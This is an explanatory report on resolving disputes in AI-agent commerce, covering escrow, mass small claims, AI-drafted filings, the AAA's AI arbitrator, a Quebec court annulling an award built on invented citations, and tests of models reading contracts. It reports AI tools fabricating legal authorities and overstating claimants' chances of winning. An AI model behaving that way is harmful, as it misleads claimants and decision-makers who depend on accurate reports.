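A buyer who pays by stablecoin has to think about disputes before paying. Arnone and Giacalone (2026) warn in *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* that even a small mistake, such as a payment to the wrong address, can cause a permanent loss. Large stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address, but they mostly do so for thefts, sanctions and court orders, not because a buyer is dissatisfied with a purchase. A court can order the seller to return the money in a new payment, which works if the seller is a known company but not if the buyer has only a wallet address.

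For a small purchase from an unfamiliar seller, escrow is the best substitute for a chargeback. Before the agent pays, the two sides need to settle several things:

- **How long the program holds the money.** The traveler noticed the bad connection after two days, so a seven-day hold would have been enough. If money costs the travel site 8% a year, holding $480 for a week costs it about 74 cents. Holding it for 120 days, to match Visa's usual deadline, costs about $12.60.
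- **What happens if nobody complains.** Paying the seller is the usual answer, but it protects the buyer only if a person hears about the purchase in time.
- **Who decides a dispute.** A jury paid for agreement is reasonable for a cracked phone. An unclear instruction needs someone who has to give reasons, and whom neither side can outvote with tokens.
- **Where the money can go.** The program should let the decider pay only the buyer, the seller or both. A dishonest decider could then still rule for the wrong side, but could not keep the money.

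Arnone and Giacalone recommend a similar division of work. Programs would register disputes, hold money and carry out outcomes, while people would keep authority over cases that need interpretation. They have not tested the design with users, but the cases above support it, because programs in those cases were fairly good at holding money and following a decision but bad at determining whether anyone deserved to be paid.

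Escrow software can fail even at the basic task of holding money. Kleros (2026) reported in January that its new escrow had treated every token as having 18 decimal places. The stablecoin USDC has six, so the escrow mishandled it until developers fixed the error. An AI agent should make a small test payment before using an unfamiliar escrow for a large one.

Escrow would help the jar companies much less. The sauce maker could deposit $12,000 for each week's order, and a decider could divide that sum after a short delivery. But the companies are arguing about up to $312,000 of future orders, and a program can divide only the money it holds. Putting the whole year's price into escrow would tie up $624,000 of the sauce maker's cash, which few small manufacturers could afford. The supplier would still need an award or judgment it could enforce against the sauce maker.

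## Handling thousands of disputes at once

The jar companies have one contract and enough at stake to pay someone to interpret it. But an AI agent can repeat the same mistake in thousands of small contracts before anyone notices. The total loss may be large even though hardly any of the contracts is worth a hearing on its own.

### 12,000 purchases in a weekend

Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman describe such a case in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, a paper that AAA-ICDR released in April 2026. In Hoffman's summary, a company gives a purchasing agent broad authority, and over one weekend the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause that makes the company indemnify the suppliers, or cover certain losses of theirs, which might include a customer's claim over a faulty part.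 On Monday, staff accept the goods, move shipments and pay invoices as normal.

The company may have ratified all 12,000 contracts, including the clause, by keeping the goods. Like the sauce maker, it can say that it didn't know, but that defense weakens with time. If it finds the error on Tuesday, it can still try to refuse the deliveries that have not arrived, but by June it will have used the goods. A simple precaution is to compare each night's contracts with the company's usual terms, since an unfamiliar clause that appears 12,000 times should be easy to spot.

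Hoffman calls this scenario "the ratification class action", since one supplier could sue on behalf of all of them. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog on financial law, reports that McCormack and Hoffman also discussed class actions over errors repeated across millions of transactions. The suppliers would be a plausible class, but US courts generally allow class actions for damages only if the shared questions outweigh the individual ones. The suppliers would therefore do better to argue ratification than apparent authority, because the agent's settings and the managers' knowledge are shared questions, while what each supplier believed about the agent's authority is an individual one. If their contracts require individual arbitration, they probably cannot bring a class action.

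Penalties can make the total much larger than anyone's actual loss. In another of Hoffman's scenarios, an agent buying for consumers accepts warranty disclaimers that break disclosure rules, and the law sets a penalty for each violation. At $500 each, 12,000 violations would cost $6 million.

### Passing the claim along

A company that loses to its suppliers will look for someone else to pay. Hoffman says those exposed to liability include the procurement platform, the agent provider, the model developer, the vendors of the agent's tools and the payment processor. He predicts that claims among them will "multiply for years" unless they agree in advance how to divide the liability. The company might sue the agent provider for not blocking the clause. The provider could then blame the model developer because the model misread the clause, or the platform for displaying it badly.

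The company could also argue that the provider was its legal agent. According to Stern and Greenwood, a court would probably consider how the customer configured the software and what terms it had accepted. If one of the company's employees made the configuration error, the company will probably bear the loss.

Liability caps limit how much each company can recover from the next. Suppose the company owes its suppliers $36,000, the provider's terms cap its liability at $12,000, and the model developer's terms cap its liability at $3,000. Even if every claim succeeds, the company bears $24,000, the provider $9,000 and the developer $3,000, and all three also pay legal fees.

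### When a claim is worth filing

Someone who cares only about the money will file a claim if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is the value of the claim and *c* is the cost of pursuing it. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses a fuller version, in which a person compares hiring a lawyer with doing the work alone and files if the better option beats doing nothing.

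Suppose the suppliers dispute 2% of the 12,000 deals, with $150 at stake in each. That makes 240 claims worth $36,000 in total. If each claim gets its own hearing at $2,000, deciding all of them costs $480,000, or more than $13 for every dollar in dispute.

Most of these suppliers would give up before a hearing. If preparing a claim costs $120 in staff time, a supplier needs a better than 80% chance of winning to make filing worthwhile. A supplier with a 60% chance would win only $90 on average, so it drops a claim it would probably win.

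If an AI agent can prepare the claim for $6, the supplier with a 60% chance will file, but so will anyone with a chance above 4%. With 240 suppliers at a 60% chance and another 2,400 at 5%, the number of claims rises from zero to 2,640, and hearing them all would cost $5.28 million. About 144 of the stronger claims would succeed, which is a real gain in access, but someone would have to separate the stronger claims from the 2,400 weak ones.

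Evidence from health insurance suggests that people abandon many good claims. Hoffman cites figures for US marketplace health plans in 2023, when patients appealed less than 1% of denials but won most of those appeals. The success rate would fall if everyone appealed, because the patients who did appeal probably had stronger cases, but many of the others would probably have won too.

### What eBay and DoorDash found

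eBay was handling huge numbers of small disputes long before AI agents could shop. Its marketplace produced some 60 million disputes a year, and software resolved 90% of them without human intervention, according to ABA Journal's *Tax boards use an online system to resolve disputes*. The buyer chose a problem from a list, such as an item that never arrived, and the software took both sides through possible solutions. Colin Rule, who designed the system, says in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* that users would rather lose quickly than win slowly, and "slowly" on eBay meant 12 days.

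eBay had some advantages that most deals between AI agents lack. Its disputes fell into a few familiar types, and for years it also owned the payment company PayPal, which made refunds easier. An argument about ratifying an indemnity clause would not fit a short list of problems. Even if software settled 90% of the 240 supplier claims, the other 24 hearings would cost $48,000, still more than all 240 claims are worth.

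Insisting on separate hearings can be expensive for a company. DoorDash, a US food delivery company, required its couriers to arbitrate individually, which kept them out of class actions. In August and September 2019, lawyers filed demands with the American Arbitration Association for 6,250 couriers, who said DoorDash had wrongly treated them as contractors instead of employees. Each case had a filing fee of $300 for the courier and $1,900 for DoorDash, according to an order by the federal judge William Alsup. DoorDash therefore owed nearly $12 million before anyone had heard a case, and it did not pay. In February 2020, Alsup ordered it to pay $9.5 million for 5,010 of the couriers, telling the company "that's what you bargained to do" (Courthouse News reported the hearing).

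Fees like these give claimants leverage whether or not their claims are good. DoorDash would have saved money by paying a courier up to $1,900 to drop a worthless claim. But DoorDash had chosen individual arbitration, and without the fees it could have ignored most claims that were too small to pursue alone.

Companies and arbitration bodies then changed the rules. DoorDash moved its disputes to another organization, CPR, and its lawyers worked with CPR on a protocol for mass arbitration, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. The couriers probably wouldn't trust rules that their opponent helped to write. In 2024 the American Arbitration Association introduced a flat starting fee for mass filings, which postponed most of the fees for individual cases. The same year, a federal appeals court reversed an order that would have made Samsung arbitrate with tens of thousands of consumers and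 pay the fees. Filing thousands of claims now puts less immediate pressure on a company.

### AI-written claims in courts and complaint bodies

People are already using AI to file more claims. Most of these claims are against employers, lenders and public bodies and don't involve purchases by AI agents, but they show what happens when *c* falls.

Shah and Levy studied US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. By the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 16.8%, and the number of these cases had risen from about 23,000 a year on average to 41,490. People filed another 29,323 in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). The growth came almost entirely from plaintiffs, and mainly in simpler cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much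 of the work. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, and 18% of those from early 2026. The timing and the types of case make AI the most likely explanation for the increase, though Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved it, since everyone got access to the tools at once.

The extra cases also make more work for each court. By mid-2025, filings, orders and other entries in the first six months of self-represented cases were 158% above the earlier average. The new cases did not look much weaker than the old ones. Among those that ended within six months, judges dismissed 63%, up from 60%, and the parties settled 23%, up from 20%. Perhaps the paperwork had been keeping out people with good claims as well as bad ones.

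It is less clear whether the new plaintiffs are better off. Self-represented people won outright in under 1% of these cases, both before and after AI tools spread. Levy told MLex that it was "sort of unclear" whether people were getting more justice in a substantive sense (MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*). *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that complaints flagged as AI-written were more likely than others to come from first-time filers, which suggests that AI is bringing new people to court, not just helping a few habitual litigants file more.

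Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has had a sharper increase. In *President's statement*, its president, Hatcher (2026), expected its workload to have grown by over 70% in three years and attributed this mainly to generative AI. *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* (iTnews) reports that ChatGPT prepared a dismissal claim and a witness statement for him in less than 10 minutes. The Commission's early research found that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal-related cases were using AI (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026, *Drowning in dismissal claims*). Hatcher also warns that AI tools can be too optimistic about a person's chances. In the filing condition, these tools lower *c* and can also raise the claimant's estimate of *p*.

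AI makes claims easier to write, but they can still take just as much work to read. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which decides complaints against banks and other financial firms, estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. It says AI can help people who struggle to express themselves in writing. But paid representatives, who can take up to 30% of a customer's compensation, have also sent it error-filled replies of about 200 pages to provisional decisions of six to eight pages.

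### Deciding claims in bulk

Any process for handling the 240 supplier claims has to be cheap but still fair to a supplier whose case is different. For example, one supplier might have given the company a discount in exchange for the indemnity clause and have the agents' messages to prove it, while the others had the clause in their standard terms.

One option is to hear a sample of the claims and apply the result to the rest. Ten hearings would cost $20,000. If suppliers won six of them, every supplier could receive 60% of their claim, or $90. But a sample of ten is too small, because the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. Test cases work better when every claim depends on the same question, such as whether the company ratified the contracts. After the UK Supreme Court clarified the law on car loan commissions, the ombudsman resolved more than 7,000 complaints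 in one quarter (Legal Futures' *Lawyers making “fewer but better” complaints to FOS*).

A supplier that gave a discount could lose its dispute because of test cases that didn't involve one. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a US appeals court refused to enforce Ticketmaster's arbitration terms, partly because the terms applied the results of test cases to customers who had no say in them. Suppliers should be able to leave the group if they can show that their dispute differs from the test cases in a relevant way.

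For a configuration error, a single correction to every contract is often better than holding hearings. The company's records should identify all 12,000 contracts, and software could remove the clause from each one. Suppliers would have to agree to this, or a court would have to order it, unless the platform's rules already allowed it. Correcting every contract also helps people who never complained. *Building Trust in Ecommerce Through Online Dispute Resolution* criticizes businesses for reserving remedies for customers who complain, which hurts those with the fewest resources and the least information. But the unusual supplier who gave a discount in exchange for the clause would lose the clause, while the company kept the discount. The company should therefore announce the change in advance and give suppliers time to object.

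Other responses are meant to discourage weak claims. The table shows how likely a claimant must be to win before filing makes sense, assuming a $150 claim that costs $6 to prepare.

| Rule | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| No charge | 4% |
| $25 deposit, refunded if the claim succeeds | 18% |
| Loser pays $200 toward the other side's costs | 59% |
| Loser pays the full $2,000 cost of a hearing | 93% |

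The deposit removes the claims with a 5% chance of winning and keeps those with a 60% chance. Hoffman points out that a lawyer's letter once showed that a person was prepared to fight, but now anyone can produce one for free. A deposit restores some of that information. The unusual supplier could easily afford $25. But a deposit can stop a poor consumer with a good case, so a tribunal should be able to waive it.

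Since April 2025, professional representatives in Britain have had to pay the ombudsman £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. Complaints fell from 68,400 in the last quarter of 2024 to 47,300 in the last quarter of 2025 (City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*). The fee may have contributed, but it doesn't explain the whole decline. About two thirds of the drop came from complaints about car loan commissions, which fell by 14,000, and the regulator had paused the handling of those complaints while it designed a single compensation scheme.

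Making the loser pay is riskier for honest claimants. The unusual supplier has good evidence, but nobody has decided a case like its own, so it might put its chances at only 55% and decide not to file. A narrower rule would charge only people who behave unreasonably. The law firm Ashurst urges Australian employers to seek costs orders against applicants who use AI to invent contract terms and pursue hopeless claims. Since October 20, 2026, the Fair Work Commission has also required people to disclose their use of AI and check what it wrote (Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop*). Checking takes an honest applicant some time but is a much smaller obstacle than a possible $2,000 bill.

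A tribunal can also cap what it spends on a claim at a percentage of the claim's value. With a 20% cap, it could spend up to $30 on a $150 claim, enough for software and perhaps a few minutes of a person's time. That is plenty for checking whether a contract contains the clause, but probably not for reading a long negotiation about a discount. The tribunal could let a supplier ask for a longer review if it identified the messages that made its case different. Because an AI agent could write such a request for each of the 240 suppliers, the tribunal should charge a small deposit and refund it if the difference is real, even if the supplier loses.

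## Arbitration by AI: how it works and whether courts enforce it

Arbitration institutions hope to make arbitration cheaper by giving AI much of the arbitrator's work. The best-known service charges $2,500 to start a case, which is far too much for a $150 supplier claim but reasonable for a dispute like the one over the jars. The winner needs an award that a court will enforce, and courts have only begun to consider how much of the work an arbitrator can leave to software.

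### The American Arbitration Association's service

The association opened its AI arbitrator on November 3, 2025, for construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. It trained the system on its own past construction awards, then refined it with examples that experts had labeled, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). A human arbitrator signs every award. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case goes like this:

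1. The claimant files a short description of the dispute, the amount claimed and the arbitration agreement, and pays the $2,500.
2. The respondent has 10 business days to agree to the AI process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the fee back, and the case moves to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that.
3. The claimant submits arguments and evidence, the respondent answers, and the claimant can reply. Each has 10 business days.
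4. The software summarizes the claims, evidence and legal authorities. Both sides check the summaries and comment on them.
5. The software picks a human arbitrator from the association's list. If either side objects, for example because of bias, the association replaces that person.
6. The software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs.

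The parties see the summaries and the signed award, but not the draft or the software's analysis of the main issues, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator revised the draft heavily or approved it after a brief review. Under the rules, both sides consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. Because a draft award already names a winner, that description seems more accurate than the American Arbitration Association's statement, on its service page *AI Arbitrator*, that the software does not decide cases on its own.

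The association says the service cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%, and attributes similar figures to "early results". However, a leaflet by the American Arbitration Association (2025) gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the service opened. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's article *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The figures must originally have come from tests or projections, not completed cases.

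Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's more optimistic estimate that a case would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, a case takes at least 45 business days, or nine weeks, so the shorter estimate depends on them filing early.

The association has since opened the service to commercial cases, which could include the jar dispute. Its page does not list the number of cases the service has decided. The service accepted construction claims of up to $25,000, according to the National Law Review, which describes disputes between health insurers and medical providers as the next planned area.

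### Decisions without a human signature

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) also launched the Resolution Simulator, which applies the same analysis to one party's documents and produces a simulated decision. No human arbitrator signs the decision, and it is not binding. The glass supplier could use a tool like this to see whether its 10% limit looks convincing, but the result would probably be too favorable because the sauce maker's evidence would be missing.

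Most systems for binding decisions by AI alone are still proposals. The IETF's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), a draft due to expire in April 2026, offered a format for "autonomous dispute resolution" between agents. Under Stone's draft, panels of AI arbitrators would hear some cases. The UK's Digital Dispute Resolution Rules, however, already let parties choose an AI agent to decide their dispute.

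### Can an AI agent agree to arbitration?

A court enforces an award only if both sides agreed to arbitrate. An AI agent that accepts a seller's terms may also be accepting an arbitration clause, and the usual rules of authority determine whether that clause binds the principal. A company that lets its agent buy on ordinary commercial terms has probably authorized an ordinary arbitration clause, because many standard terms contain one. A clause that gives the decision to AI is still unusual, so the company would have a better argument that its agent had no authority to accept it.

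In the US, a judge usually decides whether the parties ever made an arbitration agreement. A principal who disputes the agent's authority can therefore delay the arbitration, even if the judge eventually rejects the argument. Linking the seller's terms to an arbitration service, as in Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, would not prevent this delay because the link does not prove the agent's authority.

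The association's rules protect respondents by requiring their consent to the AI process after the claim arrives. Read literally, the rules require this consent even if the contract already chose that process. A company whose agent accepted such a clause could then insist on an ordinary arbitrator, though it could not necessarily go to court instead.

Consumers have stronger protection in Europe than in the US. The EU's Unfair Terms Directive lists some compulsory arbitration clauses among the terms that may be unfair, and in the UK an arbitration clause does not bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less. US courts enforce most such clauses, so a consumer who wants to avoid arbitration usually needs a general contract defense such as unconscionability, which worked for Ticketmaster's customers. Cost can be as big an obstacle as the clause. The family with the baby food subscription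 would have to pay $2,500 to dispute $780 a year.

### Who can be an arbitrator?

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which governs most US arbitration, neither clearly defines arbitration nor explicitly requires arbitrators to be human. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. This requirement favors parties who deliberately chose an AI arbitrator. But Schmitz thinks it is questionable whether an award is enforceable if no human signs off on it.

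The Act lets courts set aside awards for corruption, bias or misconduct, or because the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties granted. A party that loses before an AI arbitrator could argue that Congress had human arbitrators in mind, since a program can't be bribed. The winner could reply that the parties chose the program and that software can be biased.

The New York Convention, a treaty under which more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, does not expressly require a human arbitrator either. Under Article V(1)(d), a court can refuse to enforce an award if the tribunal or the procedure did not match the parties' agreement. If they had no agreement on this, the court looks to the law of the place of arbitration. Clear consent to an AI decision therefore removes one objection, but national law may provide grounds for others. French law, for example, allows only natural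 persons to act as arbitrators in domestic cases. Courts can also refuse to enforce awards that violate their country's public policy.

### What the parties must be told

An arbitrator who secretly uses a chatbot is a greater risk than the association's AI process, because parties who choose that process know that software will draft the award. Under the association's guidance, arbitrators should exercise independent judgment, check AI output against trusted sources and disclose the tools they use. Guidance from other institutions is uneven, and some institutions have none, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026).

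California may go further with Senate Bill 574, which the state Senate approved in January 2026. The bill would forbid arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, according to the text in Daily Journal's *AI in ADR*. The law firm Reed Smith concluded in *California Senate Bill 574 Proposes AI Regulations for Attorneys, Arbitrators* (2026) that the version it reviewed would keep the association's AI arbitrator out of California-based arbitration. In early October, the bill tracker GovBuddy still described the bill as a proposed law on its *SB 574* page. Horton told Bloomberg that a complete ban might conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration's basic features.

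### The Quebec award with invented authorities

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award because of AI-generated reasoning. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the April 22, 2026 judgment as the first publicly reported annulment on that ground. Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider, had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. The contract required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years after the authority refused to pay. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

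Jeanniot supported this result with a legal article, three court decisions and an arbitration award. Nobody could find the article. The court decisions and the award did not exist, and the reference numbers given for the decisions led to unrelated cases. Jeanniot's own reasoning relied on no other case or commentary.

Osman and its trade association, ARIHQ, asked the court to annul the award. Quebec law does not let judges reconsider whether an arbitrator decided correctly, but Justice Martin Sheehan could consider whether the arbitration had followed the agreed procedure. He held that it had not. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover only while writing that their first impression was wrong. Arbitrators can still use research assistants and reliable software if they remain responsible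 for the result.

The health authority objected that no expert had shown that Jeanniot used AI. Sheehan inferred it from the invented authorities, on the balance of probabilities, and concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. The inference of delegation is open to question, because an arbitrator could decide alone and then ask a chatbot for supporting cases, which would be careless but would not delegate the decision. Sheehan's concern about the outcome applies either way, because checking the authorities properly might have made Jeanniot reconsider.

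The dismissal may have been correct. Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract term that required notice within 120 days. On an ordinary appeal, a court might have let Jeanniot's result stand because the law supported it. Sheehan instead ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, and that arbitrator could also rule against Osman.

Under the ruling, a false citation does not automatically make an award invalid. Sheehan wrote that the result might differ if AI played a minimal part or affected a less important issue. The Quebec provision closely resembles Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out, so courts elsewhere may adopt the reasoning. Most of those courts also require that the defect be serious or have affected the outcome.

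### LaPaglia v. Valve

A similar challenge in California left the question unanswered. John LaPaglia lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve in January 2025 and asked a federal court to set the award aside. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* describes some of the evidence. The arbitrator issued the 29-page award over the holidays, 15 days after the final briefs, and had reportedly mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing. The award also included claims about Roblox and other game businesses that, according to LaPaglia, were not in the record.

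LaPaglia's side then asked ChatGPT about the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the passage was probably AI-generated. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own arbitration lawyer for submitting citations that AI had invented. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, published extracts from both sides' filings.

The court dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that federal courts need an independent basis for hearing such challenges. LaPaglia's case raised no question of federal law, and the amount at stake did not exceed $75,000, the threshold for a dispute between citizens of different states. Someone with a similar claim would generally have to go to state court.

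LaPaglia's evidence was weaker than Osman's because ChatGPT is unreliable at identifying who wrote a paragraph, and a human arbitrator can also add facts that nobody put in evidence. By contrast, anyone can check whether a cited case exists. Even so, Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough to set aside an award under the Federal Arbitration Act, because courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

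### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows AI in arbitration but regulates it. The Act treats systems that help judges apply the law to facts as "high-risk", along with similar systems for alternative dispute resolution. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* says that this category would extend to automated decisions in arbitration. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight. The Act's preamble says that AI can support judges but that humans must make the final decisions.

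The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so it applies more clearly to an AI system built to arbitrate than to a general chatbot that an arbitrator uses. The Act has no rule on whether a court must annul an award that an unlawful system helped to produce, so that depends on arbitration law.

### Assisting, drafting and deciding

| What the AI does | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Assists, for example by summarizing documents or finding cases | Generally acceptable if the arbitrator checks the output and follows any disclosure rules |
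| Drafts an award that a human reviews and signs | Probably enforceable in the US if both sides consented and the review was real, but largely untested; California's bill could prevent it there |
| Decides without human review | Doubtful as an arbitration award, though the parties' promise to accept the result may bind them as a contract |

An arbitrator who signs a draft without reading it has let the AI decide, whatever the rules call the process. Mondaq questions how arbitrators can check AI output effectively and still save the promised time. They may still have time to review the output carefully if the AI saves time mostly by organizing documents, but their signature adds little if the savings depend on their not reading those documents.

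A decision made without human review could still have some legal force. Two companies can promise to pay whatever a program decides, much as they can agree to accept an appraiser's valuation. If one refuses to pay, the other can sue for breach. Suing is usually slower than enforcing an arbitration award, and the winner might not be able to use the New York Convention to enforce the decision abroad.

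### A clause for the jar contract

The jar companies should settle how they will resolve disputes before their AI agents negotiate. A manager from each company could sign a framework agreement with a clause like this:

1. Scope: The American Arbitration Association will administer disputes about the quantity, quality, delivery or price of jars under its AI Led Arbitration Rules, using documents only. This does not include claims of fraud or disputes about an AI agent's authority.
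2. Value: Paragraph 1 applies only if $25,000 or less is at stake, including any future orders that depend on the same question.
3. Consent: Both companies agree to the AI process and will confirm their consent when a case begins. No AI agent can change this clause.
4. Model: Either company may ask which AI model and version the association will use. If it does not receive an answer within five business days, or if the same model runs either company's AI agent, it may choose an ordinary arbitrator under paragraph 6.
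5. Human review: A human arbitrator will read both sides' submissions, confirm that every legal authority in the award exists, decide the case and sign the award.
6. Other disputes: One human arbitrator will decide all other disputes between the companies under the association's ordinary commercial rules. The same applies if the AI process is unavailable or unlawful.
7. Place: The place of arbitration is New York.

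The arbitration clause covers disputes that invoices, photos and delivery notes can usually settle. Fraud claims are often hard to judge from documents because they depend on whether a witness is lying. Because managers sign the clause, neither company can later say that its AI agent had no authority to accept arbitration.

The value cap matches the limit reported for construction claims. Since courts rarely correct an arbitrator's mistakes, the cap also limits the loss from a bad decision. The companies' dispute over "reasonable adjustment" is worth up to $312,000, so it would go to an ordinary arbitrator. If the clause didn't count future orders toward a dispute's value, the supplier could bring claims for four weeks at a time, each worth $24,000, and stay below the cap. If the sauce maker had cut its order for only three weeks, $18,000 would be at stake and the AI process would apply.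 The companies could raise the cap if tests showed that the system interprets contracts like theirs accurately.

Paragraph 3 deals with the respondent's right to refuse the AI process after a claim arrives. Refusing would break the companies' agreement, but the association might still move the case to ordinary arbitration, so the companies also need paragraph 6.

Naming one AI model in the clause is risky because the association's rules do not let parties choose the model, and its developer could retire it before a dispute arises. Clauses that name an arbitration provider have failed in a similar way. When the National Arbitration Forum stopped taking consumer cases in 2009, US courts disagreed about whether contracts that named it still required arbitration. A right to ask about the model avoids that problem and lets either company object if the system might share the other's errors.

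The human review paragraph is short because every extra requirement gives the loser another possible reason to challenge the award. If the clause required five hours of review, the loser could demand the arbitrator's time records. Checking that the cited authorities exist takes little time and would have exposed the invented cases in the Quebec award. Before signing, the companies should ask the association whether it will accept this paragraph, because its rules give it sole power to apply them. New York is a reasonable place to arbitrate because it keeps the arbitration out of California while Senate Bill 574 is unresolved.

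## How accurately language models read contracts and decide cases

Testing how accurately an AI system interprets contracts like the jar companies' is hard because nobody has the correct answers to compare against. If a model and a judge disagree about "reasonable adjustment", either could be wrong. A recent experiment avoids this problem by hiding terms that the parties had agreed on.

### Hiding terms from real contracts

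Arbel and Hoffman took three contracts from US court files and removed one clause from each. They then wrote a short dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the dispute, the rest of the contract and four possible answers in random order, so guessing would score 25%. The contracts were:

- **Artist.** An agency booked a concert for a rapper, who had a fall and canceled. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission anyway, unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation.
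- **Contingency fee.** An injured worker accepted a $60,000 settlement without consulting his lawyers. The hidden clause entitled them to their full percentage.
- **Bottles.** A tea company told its bottle supplier to expect an extra order of about 110,000 bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for bottles it had made because of an order or a forecast.

The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six AI models. The public chose the right answer 55% of the time, the lawyers and judges 59%, and the models 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes, while GLM 5.1, the weakest of the six, scored 70%.

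The lawyers' 59% is a poor estimate of how well a court would do. The lawyers were volunteers answering an online survey, without briefs, witnesses, or an opponent to point out what they had missed. Their lead over the public was also too small to be statistically significant.

Bottles is the case most like the jar dispute, and the models did worst on it. They answered the first question correctly in 84 of 120 attempts, which beat the lawyers but not the public. Many of the lawyers had trouble because they assumed that only signed purchase orders counted, which is probably the usual arrangement. The second question was what price the supplier could charge. Under the hidden clause, the supplier could choose between the current market price and the cost of raw materials plus storage. None of the 84 successful attempts got this right, and 81 picked the price listed in the contract's first section.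 Arbel and Hoffman think the models missed the correct answer because this number was so conspicuous.

To check that the three contracts were not unusually easy, Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. The six models scored 87% overall, with individual scores between 84% and 92%. They recovered 98% of the hidden terms in promissory notes but only 61% of those in indemnification provisions, which parties negotiate more individually. An AI model outside the group of six wrote the questions and answer options, which might have made them easier for other models. Excluding the most closely related of the six made little difference to the result.

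### How much comes from the contract itself

A model could do well on these tests just by knowing what such contracts usually say. To check for this, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the contract's title and the questions. They also rewrote each contract to favor the other side.

| Test | Correct answers by the models |
|---|---|
| Three original contracts | 88% |
| Same questions, contract withheld | 68% |
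| Contracts rewritten to favor the other side | 60% |
| 119 further contracts | 87% |
| Those whose hidden term followed the usual practice | 94% |
| Those whose hidden term reversed it | 60% |

The models scored 63 points above guessing with the contract and 43 points above without it. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and a third from the contract's text. These shares varied a lot by case. Withholding the contract made no real difference in Bottles or the contingency fee case, but it reduced accuracy in the Artist case almost to chance.

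The last two rows explain most of the models' mistakes on the larger set. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and each of those contracts reversed a common practice. One was a license that let the licensee pass its rights to anyone without the owner's consent. An AI model sorted the terms into usual and unusual, so the 94% and 60% are approximate.

The average of 87% therefore depends on how many unusual terms the set contained. Judging by the figures, about a fifth were unusual. If half had been, the same models would have scored about 77%. Newer models may do better, but no reader can predict an unusual term if nothing else in the document hints at it.

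Arbel and Hoffman point out that 60% is still higher than any human group scored, but the comparison is weak because the humans read only the three original contracts. Nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the rewritten contracts or the unusual terms.

Another of their tests used 145 contracts and asked only which side should win. On disputes that were hard for the models, showing them the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%. The text clearly corrected many wrong expectations, but random guessing would have scored 50%.

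### Why a hidden term is not a true gap

The main limit of the experiment is that someone had originally written the missing clause, and parties who write a clause often refer to it elsewhere in the contract. In the Artist contract, for example, a section that the readers could see stated that cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission. A contract with a real gap would seldom contain such a strong hint.

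The parties in the experiment had also agreed on the answer. In a real dispute, a contract may be silent because the parties shared an understanding and didn't write it down, because neither thought of the problem, or because they disagreed and left it for later. The experiment is most like a shared understanding, and it is a reasonable guide to an oversight if the parties would easily have agreed. If they disagreed, there is no agreed term to recover, but a model will still choose one of four options if asked.

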